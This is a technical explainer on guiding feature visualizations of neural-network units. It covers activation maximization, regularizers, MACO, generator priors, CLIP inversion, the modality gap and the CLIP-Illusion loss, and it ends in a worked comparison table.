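# Guiding feature visualizations of neurons with CLIP and other vision-language models

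## What a feature visualization is, and why unguided ones are hard to read

A feature visualization is a synthetic image that shows what one part of a neural network responds to. The network under study, called the target network, is usually an image classifier, which takes in a photograph and gives a score to each of many classes, such as "ostrich" or "candle". Training sets the network's millions of numerical weights, but people can learn almost nothing from the weights alone about what any part of the network does. To make a feature visualization, an optimization procedure changes an image a little at a time until the chosen part responds strongly, and a person then looks at the result. Dumitru Erhan and colleagues introduced the idea in 2009. Without further guidance, the procedure mostly produces images that people cannot interpret, and much of the later literature is about ways to guide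 it. Since 2023, some of that guidance has come from models trained on images and their captions, above all CLIP.

### Climbing towards a higher activation

A classifier processes an image in layers. In a convolutional network, each layer contains channels, each of which applies one small filter at every position of its input and outputs a grid of numbers. A unit is any element of the network, such as a channel or a class output, whose response to an image x can be summarized as a single number, its activation a(x). For a channel, that number is usually the average over the grid. For a class output, it can be either the raw score (the logit) or the probability that the network computes from all the raw scores. Olah, Mordvintsev and Schubert (2017), in *Feature Visualization*, the article behind the standard recipe, got better-looking images from the raw score. The easiest way to raise the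 probability of "ostrich" is often to lower the scores of the other classes, which doesn't require an ostrich in the image.

Activation maximization is the search for the image that excites a unit most. Nguyen, Yosinski and Clune (2016), in *Multifaceted Feature Visualization*, pose it in essentially this form:

x* = argmax_x [a(x) − R(x)]

Here x* is the image that maximizes the expression in brackets, and R(x) is a penalty, or regularizer, that grows as the image looks less like a photograph. R is the simplest form of a prior, meaning any constraint that keeps the optimized image close to images people can recognize.

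No formula yields x* directly, so the search proceeds in steps. It starts from random noise. The network processes this image and returns the activation. Backpropagation, the procedure that also computes weight changes during training, then gives the derivative of the activation with respect to every pixel: for each red, green and blue value, how much the activation would rise if that value went up slightly. The penalty has derivatives too, and these count negatively. Every pixel value then moves a short way in the direction that its derivative indicates:

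x_new = x + η · ∇ₓ[a(x) − R(x)]

where η is the step size. The weights of the network stay fixed throughout; only the image changes. For the pictures in *Feature Visualization* the authors took 2,560 such steps.

With R set to zero, the activation climbs easily, but the image becomes a mesh of fine, high-contrast noise. An image of 224 by 224 pixels has 150,528 free values, and hardly any combinations of them resemble a photograph. Training shaped the network's responses to photographs but left its responses to other images largely unconstrained. Many tiny pixel changes, all aligned with the gradient, can therefore add up to a very strong response without forming anything a person would recognize. Adversarial examples, images with small alterations that make a classifier go wrong, exploit the same weakness. The architecture also contributes, because many layers skip positions or pool neighbouring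 ones, which leaves checkerboard patterns in the gradient. Olah, Mordvintsev and Schubert considered these patterns an important part of the cause but did not claim to understand the noise fully.

Even when something recognizable emerges, it tends to appear several times and in pieces, such as ostrich heads without bodies or eyes without faces. Nguyen, Yosinski and Clune attribute this to the optimization step, which both strengthens the ostrich already in the image and starts new pieces of ostrich elsewhere, because the gradient does not separate the two effects. When the objective is a channel's activation averaged over all positions, each additional copy increases the score.

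Even with a sensible penalty, there is also a statistical reason to distrust the optimum. Zhou, Luo and colleagues (2026), in *A Distributional View for Visual Mechanistic Interpretability*, point out that maximizing a(x) − R(x) is equivalent to finding the peak of a probability density proportional to exp(a(x) − R(x)). The regularizer therefore acts as a hidden assumption that images are likely in proportion to exp(−R(x)), and the optimized image reflects this assumption as well as the unit's response. The peak of a density in many dimensions is also a poor guide to typical samples. For 100,000 independent standard normal variables, the density is highest where all of them are zero, yet nearly every sample lies about 316 units from that point. The image x* can be just as unrepresentative of the images that excite the unit in ordinary use.

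### Penalties, random shifts and Fourier space

The oldest remedies reduce the noise directly. Total variation, a common choice for R, adds up the differences between neighbouring pixels, so it penalizes speckle much more than smooth areas. Blurring the image slightly after each step has a similar effect. Both also suppress legitimate fine detail, especially edges, though total variation preserves edges better than blurring does. Nguyen, Yosinski and Clune compared the published regularizers and thought total variation alone worked as well as total variation with random shifts. They judged the results by eye, as nearly everyone did at the time.

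With random transformations, the software shifts, rescales or rotates the image by a small random amount before each step, so the search maximizes the average activation over many slightly altered versions. A noise pattern that depends on exact alignment with the network's grid loses its effect after a shift of a few pixels, but a dog's head is still recognizable. *Feature Visualization* used shifts of up to 16 pixels, scaling by at most 5 per cent, rotation by at most 5 degrees, then a second shift of up to 8 pixels.

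The third remedy changes which quantities the search adjusts. A Fourier transform rewrites an image as a sum of waves, from broad ones that carry the overall layout to very fine ones that carry texture and noise. In photographs, the broad waves hold most of the energy. Olah, Mordvintsev and Schubert therefore optimized the wave coefficients instead of the pixels, scaled so that all frequencies have equal energy, and also removed the correlation between colour channels. The best image is in principle the same as before, but the search takes larger steps in the broad waves and smaller steps in the fine ones, so it settles on a different local optimum. The researchers could not tell whether this merely speeds up the search or also acts as a regularizer.

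All of these methods are still in use. *Resolving superposition in AI for interpretability and cross-modal alignment in patient-neuronal images* (2026) describes optimizing Fourier coefficients with a weighting that shrinks the high frequencies and two small penalties, one of them to keep backgrounds dark. *Deep Dreams Are Made of This* (2026) applies total variation and frequency filtering of the gradient inside image generators.

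The standard recipe breaks down on large recent networks. In *Unlocking Feature Visualization for Deeper Networks with Magnitude Constrained Optimization*, Fel, Boissin and colleagues (2023) visualized all 1,000 classes of a vision transformer, a newer architecture that splits the image into patches. On average, the resulting images had far more high-frequency energy than the photographs in ImageNet, the standard collection of labelled pictures used to train such classifiers. Fel and colleagues had not seen this excess in older networks, and adding more transformations did not fix it.

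Their answer, called MACO, replaces the penalty with a hard constraint. Each wave in an image has a magnitude, which is its strength, and a phase, which is its position. Earlier psychophysical experiments had shown that human recognition of objects depends mainly on phase. MACO therefore fixes the magnitudes r at their average over ImageNet and lets the search change only the phases φ:

φ* = argmax_φ E_τ [a(τ(F⁻¹(r·e^{iφ})))]

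F⁻¹ turns waves back into pixels, and E_τ is the average over random transformations τ. MACO needs only two kinds of transformation, added noise and crops that cover about a quarter of the image. It has no penalty weight to tune and half as many numbers to optimize. Fel and colleagues then gave the images to six other classifiers. For one transformer, the classifiers assigned the intended class to between 64 and 96 per cent of the MACO images, depending on the classifier, compared with 25 to 61 per cent for the Fourier recipe.

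In another experiment in the same paper, Fel and colleagues took away the random crops and then the noise as well. The average class score rose from about 5 to 8 and then to almost 12, while the images moved steadily further from real photographs. Every method that makes these pictures more natural therefore faces a tradeoff between plausibility and activation. Fel and colleagues also concede that an image may have to leave the natural spectrum to show something the network really uses.

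A natural spectrum also doesn't guarantee a coherent picture. It fixes how much of each wave the image contains, but the phases can still line up to form the same fragment repeatedly. In *VITAL*, Görgün, Schiele and Fischer (2025) found repetitive, hard-to-read patterns in both MACO and Fourier images on modern networks. They are proposing a competing method, but their example images do support the criticism. Instead of maximizing an activation, their method matches the network's internal activations to those produced by real reference images. This reintroduces photographs, so the results can reflect whatever the choice of photographs favours.

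### Units with several kinds of content

Regularizers cannot make some visualizations clear, because the unit itself responds to several unrelated kinds of content. *Zoom In* (Olah, Cammarata and colleagues, 2020) calls such units polysemantic. Its example is a channel in GoogLeNet, an ImageNet classifier from 2014, that responds to cat faces, cat legs and the fronts of cars. The researchers checked that the channel was not picking up a subtle likeness between cats and cars. Its visualizations contain eyes and whiskers, furry legs, and shiny car fronts. They attribute such units to superposition, in which a network has more features to represent than it has units, so it spreads each feature over many units and each unit helps represent several features.

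A single optimized image of a polysemantic unit mixes these contents because nothing in the objective keeps them apart. The activation is one number, and a whisker in the top left corner and a headlight in the bottom right both raise it. Optimization therefore pushes each patch of the image towards whichever content is nearest.

A milder version of this problem affects units that have a single meaning but many appearances. An output for "bell pepper" has to respond to red peppers and green ones, whole or sliced, and a plain visualization blends them. To separate them, Nguyen, Yosinski and Clune sorted the training images of a class into ten clusters, averaged the 15 images nearest the centre of each cluster, and began the search from that blurred average. This produced one image of a red pepper and another of a green one. For the "grocery store" output, some images showed rows of produce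 and another showed a storefront. The separation was less clean in the layers just before the output. One unit there produced something between a turtle and a scuba diver, and the photographs that activated it most showed turtles and divers, but also whales and sharks. The researchers could not decide whether the unit represented "something underwater" or a mix of unrelated things.

One can also generate several images at once and penalize their similarity. *Feature Visualization* did this for the GoogLeNet channel and got cats, foxes and cars, but the images occasionally contained stray details, such as eyes, that appeared only because the images had to differ.

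A more radical approach is to explain directions in a layer, which are weighted combinations of its channels, instead of single units. *Disentangling Neuron Representations with Concept Vectors* (2023) examines a polysemantic unit, number 35 in a late layer with 2,048 channels, whose visualization nobody could interpret. It identifies two directions in that layer, one for each kind of image that excited the unit. Optimizing along either direction gave a picture much closer to one recognizable category. Sparse autoencoders are small auxiliary networks that now find many such directions at once by breaking a layer's activity into a large dictionary of them. Many recent visualizations show a dictionary entry instead of a channel.

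### Top-activating images, and an optimum beyond nature

A much simpler way to find out what excites a unit is to run a large collection of photographs through the network, sort them by activation and look at the first dozen. These top-activating images look natural because they are real photographs. If a polysemantic unit responds to both cats and cars, the two usually appear in separate pictures. Images further down the ranking also show what excites the unit moderately, whereas optimization typically yields one extreme.

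The drawback is that the results depend on the collection of photographs. The collection should resemble the training data, which outsiders may not know, and it may not contain the most informative image. Pennisi, Bellitto and colleagues (2024) note in *DiffExplainer* that scoring every photograph for every unit also takes a lot of computation. Nguyen, Dosovitskiy and colleagues (2016) describe a subtler problem in *Synthesizing the preferred inputs for neurons in neural networks*. If the photograph that most excites a unit shows a lawn mower on grass, we can't tell from the photograph whether the unit is responding to the mower or the grass. Grass that appears in an image that started as noise is better evidence that grass raises the activation.

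Zhou and colleagues add two statistical concerns, supported by proofs and a two-dimensional toy example. Strong responses are rare, so if a researcher keeps all images above some threshold, many will be barely above it, and a small change in the threshold can change much of the set. Keeping only the top-ranked images repeatedly returns the same few extreme prototypes. Olah, Cammarata and colleagues recommend using both optimization and photographs, which seems right. Optimization shows what causes the response, while photographs show how the unit behaves in practice and whether it also responds to a second kind of content.

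The optimum can lie far from anything in a collection of photographs, as Bladon and Bent (2026) show in *Feature Visualization Recovers Known Cortical Selectivity from TRIBE v2*. TRIBE v2 is a network that takes a video and predicts the brain response a scanner would record at some 20,000 points of the cortex. Bladon and Bent treated whole brain regions as units, including the fusiform face area, which in people responds more to faces than to other objects. They optimized a grey image in Fourier space for 3,000 steps to maximize the predicted response in the target region minus the average response everywhere else. For the face area, eyes, noses and jaw lines appeared in all five runs. The best image produced a predicted response of +0.339, compared with +0.080 for a photograph of a face, +0.039 for a line drawing of one, and −0.020 for random noise.

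So the synthetic image had about four times the effect of a real face, although it looked much less like one. The exact ratio means little, because the comparison uses a single photograph and the responses are a model's predictions, not brain measurements. The direction of the gap matters more, and it is what we would expect from the argument about peaks and typical members. Bladon and Bent call such images super-stimuli. They also noticed that their clearest face did not have the highest activation, and they advise choosing representative images by inspection. When they allowed colour, the predicted response hardly changed (+0.343), but the search added noise in the form of a fine pink and teal texture over the face.

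### A second network shapes the picture

Bladon and Bent deliberately did without a learned prior, because a face in the output might then have come from the prior. Nguyen, Dosovitskiy and colleagues had taken the other course ten years earlier. They used a generator, a network that turns a short list of numbers, the code y, into a realistic image G(y), and they let the search change the code instead of the pixels:

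y* = argmax_y [a(G(y)) − λ‖y‖]

The gradient runs from the unit back through the target network, the image and the generator to the code, while both networks stay fixed. The search can therefore only produce images that the generator can draw. The results looked far more like photographs than any earlier visualizations, and included whole table lamps and a brambling with feathers. The settings were chosen for image quality, and the paper reports that a unit's activation had no correlation with how recognizable its picture was.

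The table lamp could have come from the unit or from the generator, and the paper includes a good test for separating the two. It trained three classifiers on 2,000 classes each, 1,000 with ordinary images and 1,000 with spoiled ones. The spoiled images were cut into quarters and shuffled for one classifier, had their colour channels swapped for another, and were blurred for the third. The same generator, which had never been trained on spoiled images, then produced cut-up objects, wrong colours and washed-out detail for the spoiled classes, and normal-looking images for the rest. At least these large properties therefore came from the units. The generator also affected the results. It drew faces badly, and image quality fell as the target network's architecture became less like that of the network whose features the generator had learned to invert. Fel and colleagues argue that the two contributions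 cannot be disentangled in any such method. The spoiled-class test shows that this claim is too strong for layout, colour and sharpness, but it doesn't settle whether a particular object in the background belongs to the unit.

Most of the recent work uses CLIP as its second model, which compares images with texts but does not generate images. Radford, Kim and colleagues at OpenAI trained it on 400 million images from the internet and their accompanying texts (*Learning Transferable Visual Models From Natural Language Supervision*, 2021). CLIP consists of an image encoder and a text encoder, two networks that turn their inputs into vectors, or lists of numbers, of the same length. In training, it received 32,768 pairs at a time and computed the similarity of every image to every text in the batch. The training objective raised the similarity of the true pairs and lowered that of the billion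 or so false ones. This produced a joint embedding, a single space in which a photograph of a dog on a beach lies close to the words "a dog on a beach". The CLIP similarity of an image and a text measures this closeness as the cosine of the angle between the image vector u and the text vector v, cos(u, v) = u·v / (‖u‖‖v‖), which is 1 when the vectors point the same way and 0 when they are at right angles. Like an activation, it has a gradient with respect to the pixels.

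## How a caption can serve as a target for an image

To turn CLIP similarity into an objective for making images, one keeps the text fixed and lets only the image change. The text encoder runs once, on a caption such as "a photo of an ostrich", and returns a vector v. The image encoder runs at every step, on the current image x, and returns a vector u(x). The objective is the similarity of the two:

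s(x) = cos(u(x), v) = û(x)·v̂

where a hat marks a vector scaled to length one. Backpropagation carries the derivative through the image encoder to the pixels:

∇ₓs = J(x)ᵀ (v̂ − s·û) / ‖u‖

J(x) is the matrix of how strongly each pixel value affects each component of u. The expression in brackets is the part of the caption's direction that is still missing from the image's direction, and it shrinks to zero as the two vectors align.

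Following this gradient is activation maximization applied to CLIP itself. Radford and colleagues observe that the text encoder in effect produces the weights of a linear classifier, with one class for each input text. So s(x) is CLIP's output for one class, and typing a new phrase adds another.

The exact wording of the phrase affects v. A bare class name can be ambiguous: a "crane" is a bird or a machine, and a "boxer" is a dog or an athlete. Single words were also rare among the texts in CLIP's training data. When Radford and colleagues put class names into the template "A photo of a {label}.", accuracy on ImageNet rose by 1.3 percentage points. Averaging the embeddings of 80 templates, among them "a photo of a big {label}" and "a photo of a small {label}", added another 3.5. The average keeps the object that the wordings have in common, while the effects of "big" and "small" partly cancel.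 These gains were in classifying photographs, but the same average can also serve as v in image synthesis, where it gives the search less reward for matching details specific to one phrasing.

Artists and researchers began steering image generators with this gradient in 2021. *VQGAN-CLIP* (Crowson, Biderman and colleagues, 2022) describes a system that had been public since April of that year; Ryan Murdock developed a very similar one at the same time. It joins CLIP to VQGAN, a generator that composes images from a learned codebook of visual elements. At each of 400 steps, the generator produces an image from its code, CLIP compares the image with the prompt, and the gradient passes back through both networks to adjust the code. Nguyen, Dosovitskiy and colleagues had used the same arrangement in 2016, but to maximize a unit's activation instead of the similarity to a prompt. Human raters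 scored how well images matched 12 prompts. VQGAN-CLIP averaged 4.6 out of 5, and the better of two released versions of GLIDE, a text-to-image model from OpenAI, averaged 3.3. The researchers chose the prompts themselves, but they gave the competing models an advantage by taking the best of five images from each and only one from their own. By the time the paper appeared, people had used the system more than 10 million times through commercial websites.

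### What CLIP's training rewards

In VQGAN-CLIP the generator helps keep the images recognizable. CLIP's own training gives no such assurance, as its loss function shows. Take a batch of N images with their texts, and let uᵢ and vⱼ be the embeddings of image i and text j, scaled to length one. The first half of the loss is

L(image→text) = −(1/N) Σᵢ log [ exp(uᵢ·vᵢ/τ) / Σⱼ exp(uᵢ·vⱼ/τ) ]

The fraction is the probability that CLIP assigns to the true text of image i among all N texts in the batch. The second half, L(text→image), uses the probability of each text's true image among all N images, and the full loss is the average of the two halves. The loss is called contrastive because it compares each true pair with the false ones. The temperature τ controls how strongly small differences in similarity affect the probabilities. Training adjusts τ along with the weights. It began at 0.07 and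 ended at 0.01, the lowest value Radford and colleagues allowed because training became unstable below it.

Suppose a photograph has a cosine of 0.30 with its own caption and 0.15 with each of the other 32,767 captions in the batch. Dividing the difference of 0.15 by τ = 0.01 gives 15, and e¹⁵ is about 3.3 million. The true caption therefore receives 99 per cent of the probability, and the loss for this photograph is almost zero, even though 0.30 is far from a perfect match. Adding the same amount to every cosine in the batch would not change the loss, because the extra factor appears in both the numerator and the denominator and cancels. The loss therefore depends on how much closer an image is to its own caption than to the others, not on the absolute level of similarity.

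Contrastive training also doesn't force an encoder to represent differences that don't help it tell apart the captions in a batch. Word order is probably an example. Few batches contain two captions with the same words in a different order, so ignoring the order raises the encoder's loss only slightly. *What do we learn from inverting CLIP models?* (Kazemi, Chegini et al., 2024) reports that optimizing an image for "A big dog chasing a small kitten" produced a big kitten chasing a small dog.

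The most important omission is realism. Every image in the loss came from the internet with a text, so training never requires the encoder to distinguish plausible images from implausible ones. The embedding is also too small to record the difference fully. Common versions of CLIP compress the 150,528 values of a 224 by 224 image into 512 numbers, so around any image there are at least 150,016 independent directions in which the pixels can change without, to a first approximation, changing the embedding. A vast number of images, realistic or not, therefore share nearly the same embedding.

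An image's CLIP embedding can change substantially while its visible content barely changes. In *On the Separation of Human and AI-Generated Images in CLIP Embedding Space*, Asperti (2026) followed gradients through CLIP to move AI-generated paintings along the direction in which the embeddings of a large collection of paintings vary most. In four examples, no pixel value changed by more than 5 per cent of its range, and the changes were almost invisible, but the embeddings moved by 0.21 to 0.47 on a sphere of radius one. Gradient ascent directly on the pixels therefore tends to produce adversarial noise, as it does with classifiers.

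### Keeping the search away from noise

CLIP inversion means finding an image whose embedding matches a given text, without a generator. Kazemi and colleagues used it to study what CLIP has learned, including its social biases. Their objective combines the similarity with penalties that the standard recipe for feature visualization also uses:

max over x of E_A[cos(u(A(x)), v)] − α·TV(x) − β·‖x‖₁

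TV is total variation, ‖x‖₁ is the sum of the absolute pixel values, and α and β are weights. A is a random alteration of the image, and E_A is the average over a batch of differently altered copies. The software rotates each copy by up to 30 degrees, shifts it by up to a tenth of its width and height, scales it by a factor of 0.7 to 1.2, and varies its brightness, contrast and colour. It also adds noise to about half the copies.

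As in the standard recipe, these alterations weaken noise patterns that depend on exact pixel positions. Crowson and colleagues also noted that the gradient from a single image is noisy, and that averaging over many copies makes each step more reliable. When they compared alterations one at a time, they found that shifts and rotations reduced clutter and duplicated objects, changes of perspective made three-dimensional shapes more consistent, and added noise separated the foreground from the background.

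Kazemi and colleagues also increase the image's resolution during the search, which runs for 3,400 steps. The image starts at 64 by 64 pixels, grows to 128 by 128 at step 900 and reaches 224 by 224 at step 1,800. The first image has 12,288 values, about a twelfth of the final number, and is too coarse to hold the finest noise. Raising the similarity at this stage requires arranging the large shapes and colours. When the resolution increases, the layout is already recognizable, and the remaining steps mostly add detail.

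This procedure produced recognizable pictures for prompts such as "panda mad scientist mixing sparkling chemicals", a scene unlikely to appear in CLIP's training data. Inverting a CLIP model trained on 400 million pairs gave much better images than inverting models of the same type trained on 12 or 15 million. The comparison rests on example images, and the models were also trained on different kinds of data, so the amount of data is only a plausible explanation for the difference.

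Fort and Whitaker (2025), in *Direct Ascent Synthesis*, optimize all resolutions at once. They write the image as a sum of components, from a single pixel stretched over the whole picture up to a full grid of 224 by 224:

x = x₀ + ½ tanh( Σᵣ upscale(zᵣ) )

Here x₀ is a starting image, for example plain grey, zᵣ is the component with r by r pixels, and the function tanh keeps the result within the permitted range of colours. *Representations of Text and Images Align From Layer One* (Wybitul, Rando and colleagues, 2026) presents the method in this form. The sum can form any image that pixels can, but it changes the path of the search. The derivative for one cell of a coarse component is a weighted sum of the derivatives for all the pixels under it. These cancel where they alternate in sign, as they do for fine noise, but add up where neighbouring pixels need the same change, so the coarse component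 moves quickly there. The Fourier parameterization in the standard recipe speeds up broad structure for a similar reason. The method also uses random shifts of up to 56 pixels and added noise.

Fort and Whitaker also use several CLIP models together. An adversarial pattern exploits peculiarities of one network that a second network with different weights is less likely to share. An image that three models all match to the caption is therefore more likely to contain what the caption describes.

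The newest of these methods, from *Implicit Inversion Turns CLIP into a Decoder* (D'Orazio, Briglia and colleagues, 2026), optimizes the weights of a small network instead of pixels. The network takes the coordinates of a point and returns its colour. Its early layers carry coarse structure and its later layers fine detail, and the largest optimization steps shift from the early layers to the later ones. The search begins with a blurred photograph whose caption resembles the prompt, and an extra term keeps the result close to the embeddings of similar photographs. D'Orazio and colleagues compared the methods on 10,000 captions of everyday photographs. They measured realism with the Fréchet Inception Distance (FID), which compares the statistics of synthesized and real images and is lower when the two are more alike.

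| What the search changes | Similarity to caption | FID |
|---|---|---|
| Pixels, at three resolutions in turn | 0.61 | 140 |
| All resolutions at once, one CLIP model | 0.23 | 162 |
| All resolutions at once, three CLIP models | 0.37 | 122 |
| Weights of a coordinate network | 0.39 | 73 |

The procedure of Kazemi and colleagues, in the first row, reached by far the highest similarity, but its FID was nearly twice that of the coordinate network. Direct Ascent Synthesis improved on both measures when it used three CLIP models instead of one. Among the inversions, the method with the lowest FID was tested by its own developers, and some of its realism surely comes from the photographs they fed into the search. None of the inversions comes close to the FID of 23 reached by a latent diffusion model, which was trained to generate images from text.

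Because similarity in the network used for optimization is such weak evidence, Wybitul and colleagues tested their images on a different network. They applied Direct Ascent Synthesis to Gemma 3, a Google language model that also accepts images, to find images whose internal representation matched that of a word such as "Jupiter". They then asked GPT-5, which was not used in the search, to guess what each image showed. When the question named the category, GPT-5 recognized more than half of the animals synthesized from the first layer. Without that hint, only animals were reliably recognizable. If an independent model recognizes the object, the search has found real visual content, but a failure may mean only that the optimization went badly.

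### The gap between images and texts

The best match in the table has a cosine of 0.61, about twice as high as real photographs and their captions usually reach. *FoCLIP* (2025) gives 0.3 as the typical ceiling even for a text that fits its image well, which is an angle of more than 70 degrees.

Similarities stay this low because images and texts occupy separate regions of the joint embedding. Liang, Zhang and colleagues (2022), in *Mind the Gap*, embedded 5,000 photographs and their captions with CLIP and found each group in a narrow cone of its own. They named the separation the modality gap and measured it as the distance between the centres of the two groups:

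Δ = ‖m_I − m_T‖, with m_I = (1/n) Σᵢ uᵢ and m_T = (1/n) Σᵢ vᵢ

For CLIP, Δ was 0.82. Two randomly chosen images had an average cosine of 0.47, and two randomly chosen captions 0.51. The squared length of each centre equals the average cosine within its group, so the average cosine between an image and an unrelated caption is roughly m_I·m_T = (0.47 + 0.51 − 0.82²)/2, or about 0.15. By comparison, 0.3 is a very good match. On average, a photograph is closer to an unrelated photograph than to its own caption.

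Researchers still disagree about what causes the gap. Liang and colleagues attribute it partly to random initial weights, because two untrained encoders already send their outputs into different cones. But when they started training with almost no gap (0.04), it grew to 0.75. Moving the embeddings of a trained CLIP model closer together also raised the loss at a temperature of 0.01, though this effect gradually disappeared at higher temperatures. In *On the modality gap and the contrastive loss in multi-modal representation learning*, Mager, Nassar and Hansen (2026) gave both encoders the same kind of input. The encoders had identical starting weights and received different views of the same handwritten digits, yet at low temperature their embeddings separated almost immediately. Mager, Nassar and Hansen attribute this to the denominator of the loss, which pushes each embedding away from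 all the non-matching embeddings produced by the other encoder. Two independent encoders can partly reduce this term by moving their whole sets of embeddings apart. *It's Not a Modality Gap* (2024) had reached a similar conclusion and proposed the name "contrastive gap". *Decipher the Modality Gap in Multimodal Contrastive Learning* (2025) surveys other explanations, including insufficient training and captions that leave out much of what their images contain. The digit experiment seems to me hard to reconcile with the view that the gap depends on differences between images and language, though such differences may well widen it.

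The gap also occurs in models other than the original CLIP. *Cross-Modal Redundancy and the Geometry of Vision-Language Embeddings* (2026) documents it in six models, including the newer SigLIP and SigLIP2. *Bigger Text Encoders Can Hurt CLIP Zero-Shot Performance* (2026) found in its experiments that the gap mostly shrank as the encoders grew.

For image synthesis, the gap means that a caption's embedding is a slightly wrong target. One can split the similarity, for vectors of length one, into two terms:

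u·v = u·m_T + u·(v − m_T)

The first term is the same for every caption and increases as the image moves towards the region of texts in general. The average cosine among captions is 0.51, so the shared part m_T accounts for about half of the squared length of a typical v. Only the second term depends on what the caption is about. Photographs do not lie in the region of texts, so once the similarity climbs well past 0.3, the image has probably moved away from the region of photographs. This would also help to explain why a single image can be optimized to score highly for many unrelated prompts at once, although people can't recognize the prompts in it. *Fooling Contrastive Language-Image Pre-trained Models with CLIPMasterPrints* (Freiberger, 2023) produced such images and found that this weakness is related to the modality gap.

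A simple correction is to subtract the average embedding of each group before taking the cosine, so that the shared part drops out. Wybitul and colleagues do this inside Gemma 3, with the average over 100 ordinary words on the text side and a plain grey image on the other. D’Orazio and colleagues instead rotate the target. They look up the captions nearest to the prompt in a large collection, together with the images that belong to them, and compute the rotation R that best carries those captions onto their images:

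min over R of ‖R·E_T − E_I‖, subject to RᵀR = I

The columns of E_T and E_I are the embeddings of the captions and of the images. The search then aims at R·v, which is closer to where an image with that content would be. Without this step, images reportedly tend to show artifacts and hallucinated text. Closing the gap between caption and image embeddings may not be a good idea in general, though. *Decipher the Modality Gap in Multimodal Contrastive Learning* notes that two earlier attempts to narrow it after training could make CLIP worse at other tasks.

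### What the caption leaves out

Better targets and search paths improve the picture of what CLIP associates with a phrase, but they don't connect that picture to any other network. Suppose two classifiers each have an "ostrich" output, and one responds mainly to the bird's long neck while the other responds mainly to dry grass. Given the same random start, inverting CLIP for "a photo of an ostrich" produces the same image in both cases, because neither classifier is used in the calculation. Any grass in the image comes from CLIP's associations with the phrase. A caption specifies only what the image should resemble, so for the image to depend on the target network, the objective must also include the activation of one of that network's units.

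## Rewarding an image for exciting a neuron and matching a class name

The simplest way to make a guided picture depend on the target network is to reward both the unit's activation and the guide's score. Researchers combined a unit's activation with a steering signal before they used CLIP as a guide. Goh, Olah and colleagues (2021), in *Multimodal Neurons in Artificial Neural Networks*, studied the units of CLIP's own image encoder, so CLIP was their target network. Many of its units respond to one subject in very different forms. One responds to photographs of Spider-Man in costume, comics and drawings of him, and the written word "spider". The researchers classified a sample of 50 units by hand and found 76 per cent interpretable and another 18 per cent polysemantic, with interpretable parts. A plain visualization of a unit that responds to several forms either mixes them together or shows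 only one.

Their remedy, faceted feature visualization, steers the search towards one form, or facet, that the researcher picks in advance, such as faces, text or architecture. The researcher collects images of that theme and trains a linear probe, a classifier that merely adds up weighted activations, to tell them apart from ordinary photographs. The probe works on the activations in a lower layer of the target network, and its weights w then enter the objective:

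max over x of f(g(x)) + wᵀ[ g(x) ⊙ ∇f(g(x)) ]

Here g(x) is the list of lower-layer activations, and f is the rest of the computation up to the unit, so f(g(x)) is the unit's activation a(x). The symbol ⊙ multiplies two lists entry by entry. Each entry of g ⊙ ∇f is a lower-layer activation times its effect on the unit, which is roughly its contribution cₖ to the unit's response. If f were exactly linear, with no constant term, the contributions would add up to a(x), and the whole objective would be

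Σₖ (1 + wₖ) cₖ

The probe therefore gives more weight to contributions that fit the theme. A lower-layer activation that doesn't affect the unit adds nothing to the score, even if it is very typical of faces. The more obvious objective, f(g(x)) + wᵀg(x), rewards everything face-like in the image. Goh and colleagues found that it gave far worse pictures, and they think this is because it also rewards activations that don't affect the unit.

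Each new facet needs its own collection of images and its own probe. With CLIP, a researcher can type a phrase instead.

### Building the CLIP-Illusion loss

Ju, Park and Lee (2023), in *NeuroInspect*, describe a procedure for finding out why an image classifier makes mistakes. CLIP-Illusion is the part of it that produces pictures. It visualizes units in the penultimate layer, just before the decision layer, which turns their activations into class scores:

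l_c = Σₖ β_{c,k} aₖ + b_c

The weight β_{c,k} is the amount by which unit k counts for or against class c, and b_c is a constant. CLIP-Illusion shows a unit in the context of one class at a time, for example what unit 0 responds to in a picture of a fireboat. Its loss, which the search minimizes, takes shape in three steps. It starts with the unit's activation a and the class logit l:

−(a + γl)

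The number γ lies between 0 and 1 and controls the influence of the class. Substituting the formula for the logit shows what this rewards. For unit n and class c,

a_n + γl_c = (1 + γβ_{c,n}) a_n + γ Σ_{k≠n} β_{c,k} aₖ + γb_c

So the objective rewards the image for exciting unit n and, at a lower rate, for exciting every other unit that raises the class logit. Unless γ is zero, the image shows a direction in the penultimate layer tilted from the unit towards the class, rather than the unit alone. A high total also doesn't guarantee a high activation. With γ = 0.5, a total of 25 can come from an activation of 20 and a logit of 10, or from an activation of 10 and a logit of 30.

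Ju and colleagues limit γ because a strong class term can suppress the unit. When they varied γ, low values gave nearly the same image for different classes. Higher values brought out features specific to each class and lowered the unit's activation somewhat.

Both terms so far come from the classifier, and noise can raise a logit as easily as it raises an activation. The next step therefore brings in CLIP:

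D = cos(u(x), v)

As before, u(x) is CLIP's embedding of the image and v is that of the text, here the class name averaged over several sentence templates. Ju and colleagues call D a cosine distance, but they describe maximizing the similarity, and their final loss does fall as D rises. D must therefore be the cosine itself, which is largest when image and text match, and not a distance, which would be smallest. The final loss is a product:

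L = −(D + ε)(a + γl)

where ε is a small positive constant.

Multiplying the two scores avoids a problem of scale. CLIP similarities are a few tenths, while activations and logits can reach the tens, so a plain sum would need a carefully chosen weight. When both factors are positive, maximizing the product is the same as maximizing log S + log(D + ε), where S = a + γl. A 1 per cent rise in S therefore increases the product exactly as much as a 1 per cent rise in D + ε.

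### What each network contributes to a step

By the product rule, the direction in which the pixels move is

−∇L = (D + ε)(∇a + γ∇l) + S∇D

Each model's score weights the other model's gradient. CLIP therefore has little influence while S is close to zero, and its influence grows as the unit's activation and the class logit increase. Logits can be negative, and if the class logit is low enough to make S negative, the last term changes sign and pushes the image away from the class name until S rises above zero.

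The last term, S∇D, has a more lasting weakness. The target network contributes only the number S, which scales every pixel's derivative by the same factor, so in this term CLIP alone determines which pixels change and how. CLIP can therefore add content that the unit doesn't respond to at all, as long as this content doesn't lower S too much. The objective of Goh and colleagues filters its steering signal through the unit at every step, but CLIP-Illusion has no such filter during the search. It deals with stray content only afterwards, by covering parts of the finished image.

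Without the constant ε, the classifier's gradient would have a weight of zero whenever an image's CLIP similarity was zero, and the unit would not influence the search. Ju and colleagues added ε for target networks whose classes CLIP represents poorly, though their pictures for a classifier of Lego bricks were still hard to read. Raising ε weakens CLIP's guidance, because a given change in D then makes a smaller proportional difference to D + ε.

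An invented example shows how much can depend on this constant. Image A excites the unit and the class more, and image B matches the class name better:

| | S | D | Product with ε = 0.1 | Product with ε = 1 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Image A | 30 | 0.20 | 9.0 | 36 |
| Image B | 25 | 0.28 | 9.5 | 32 |

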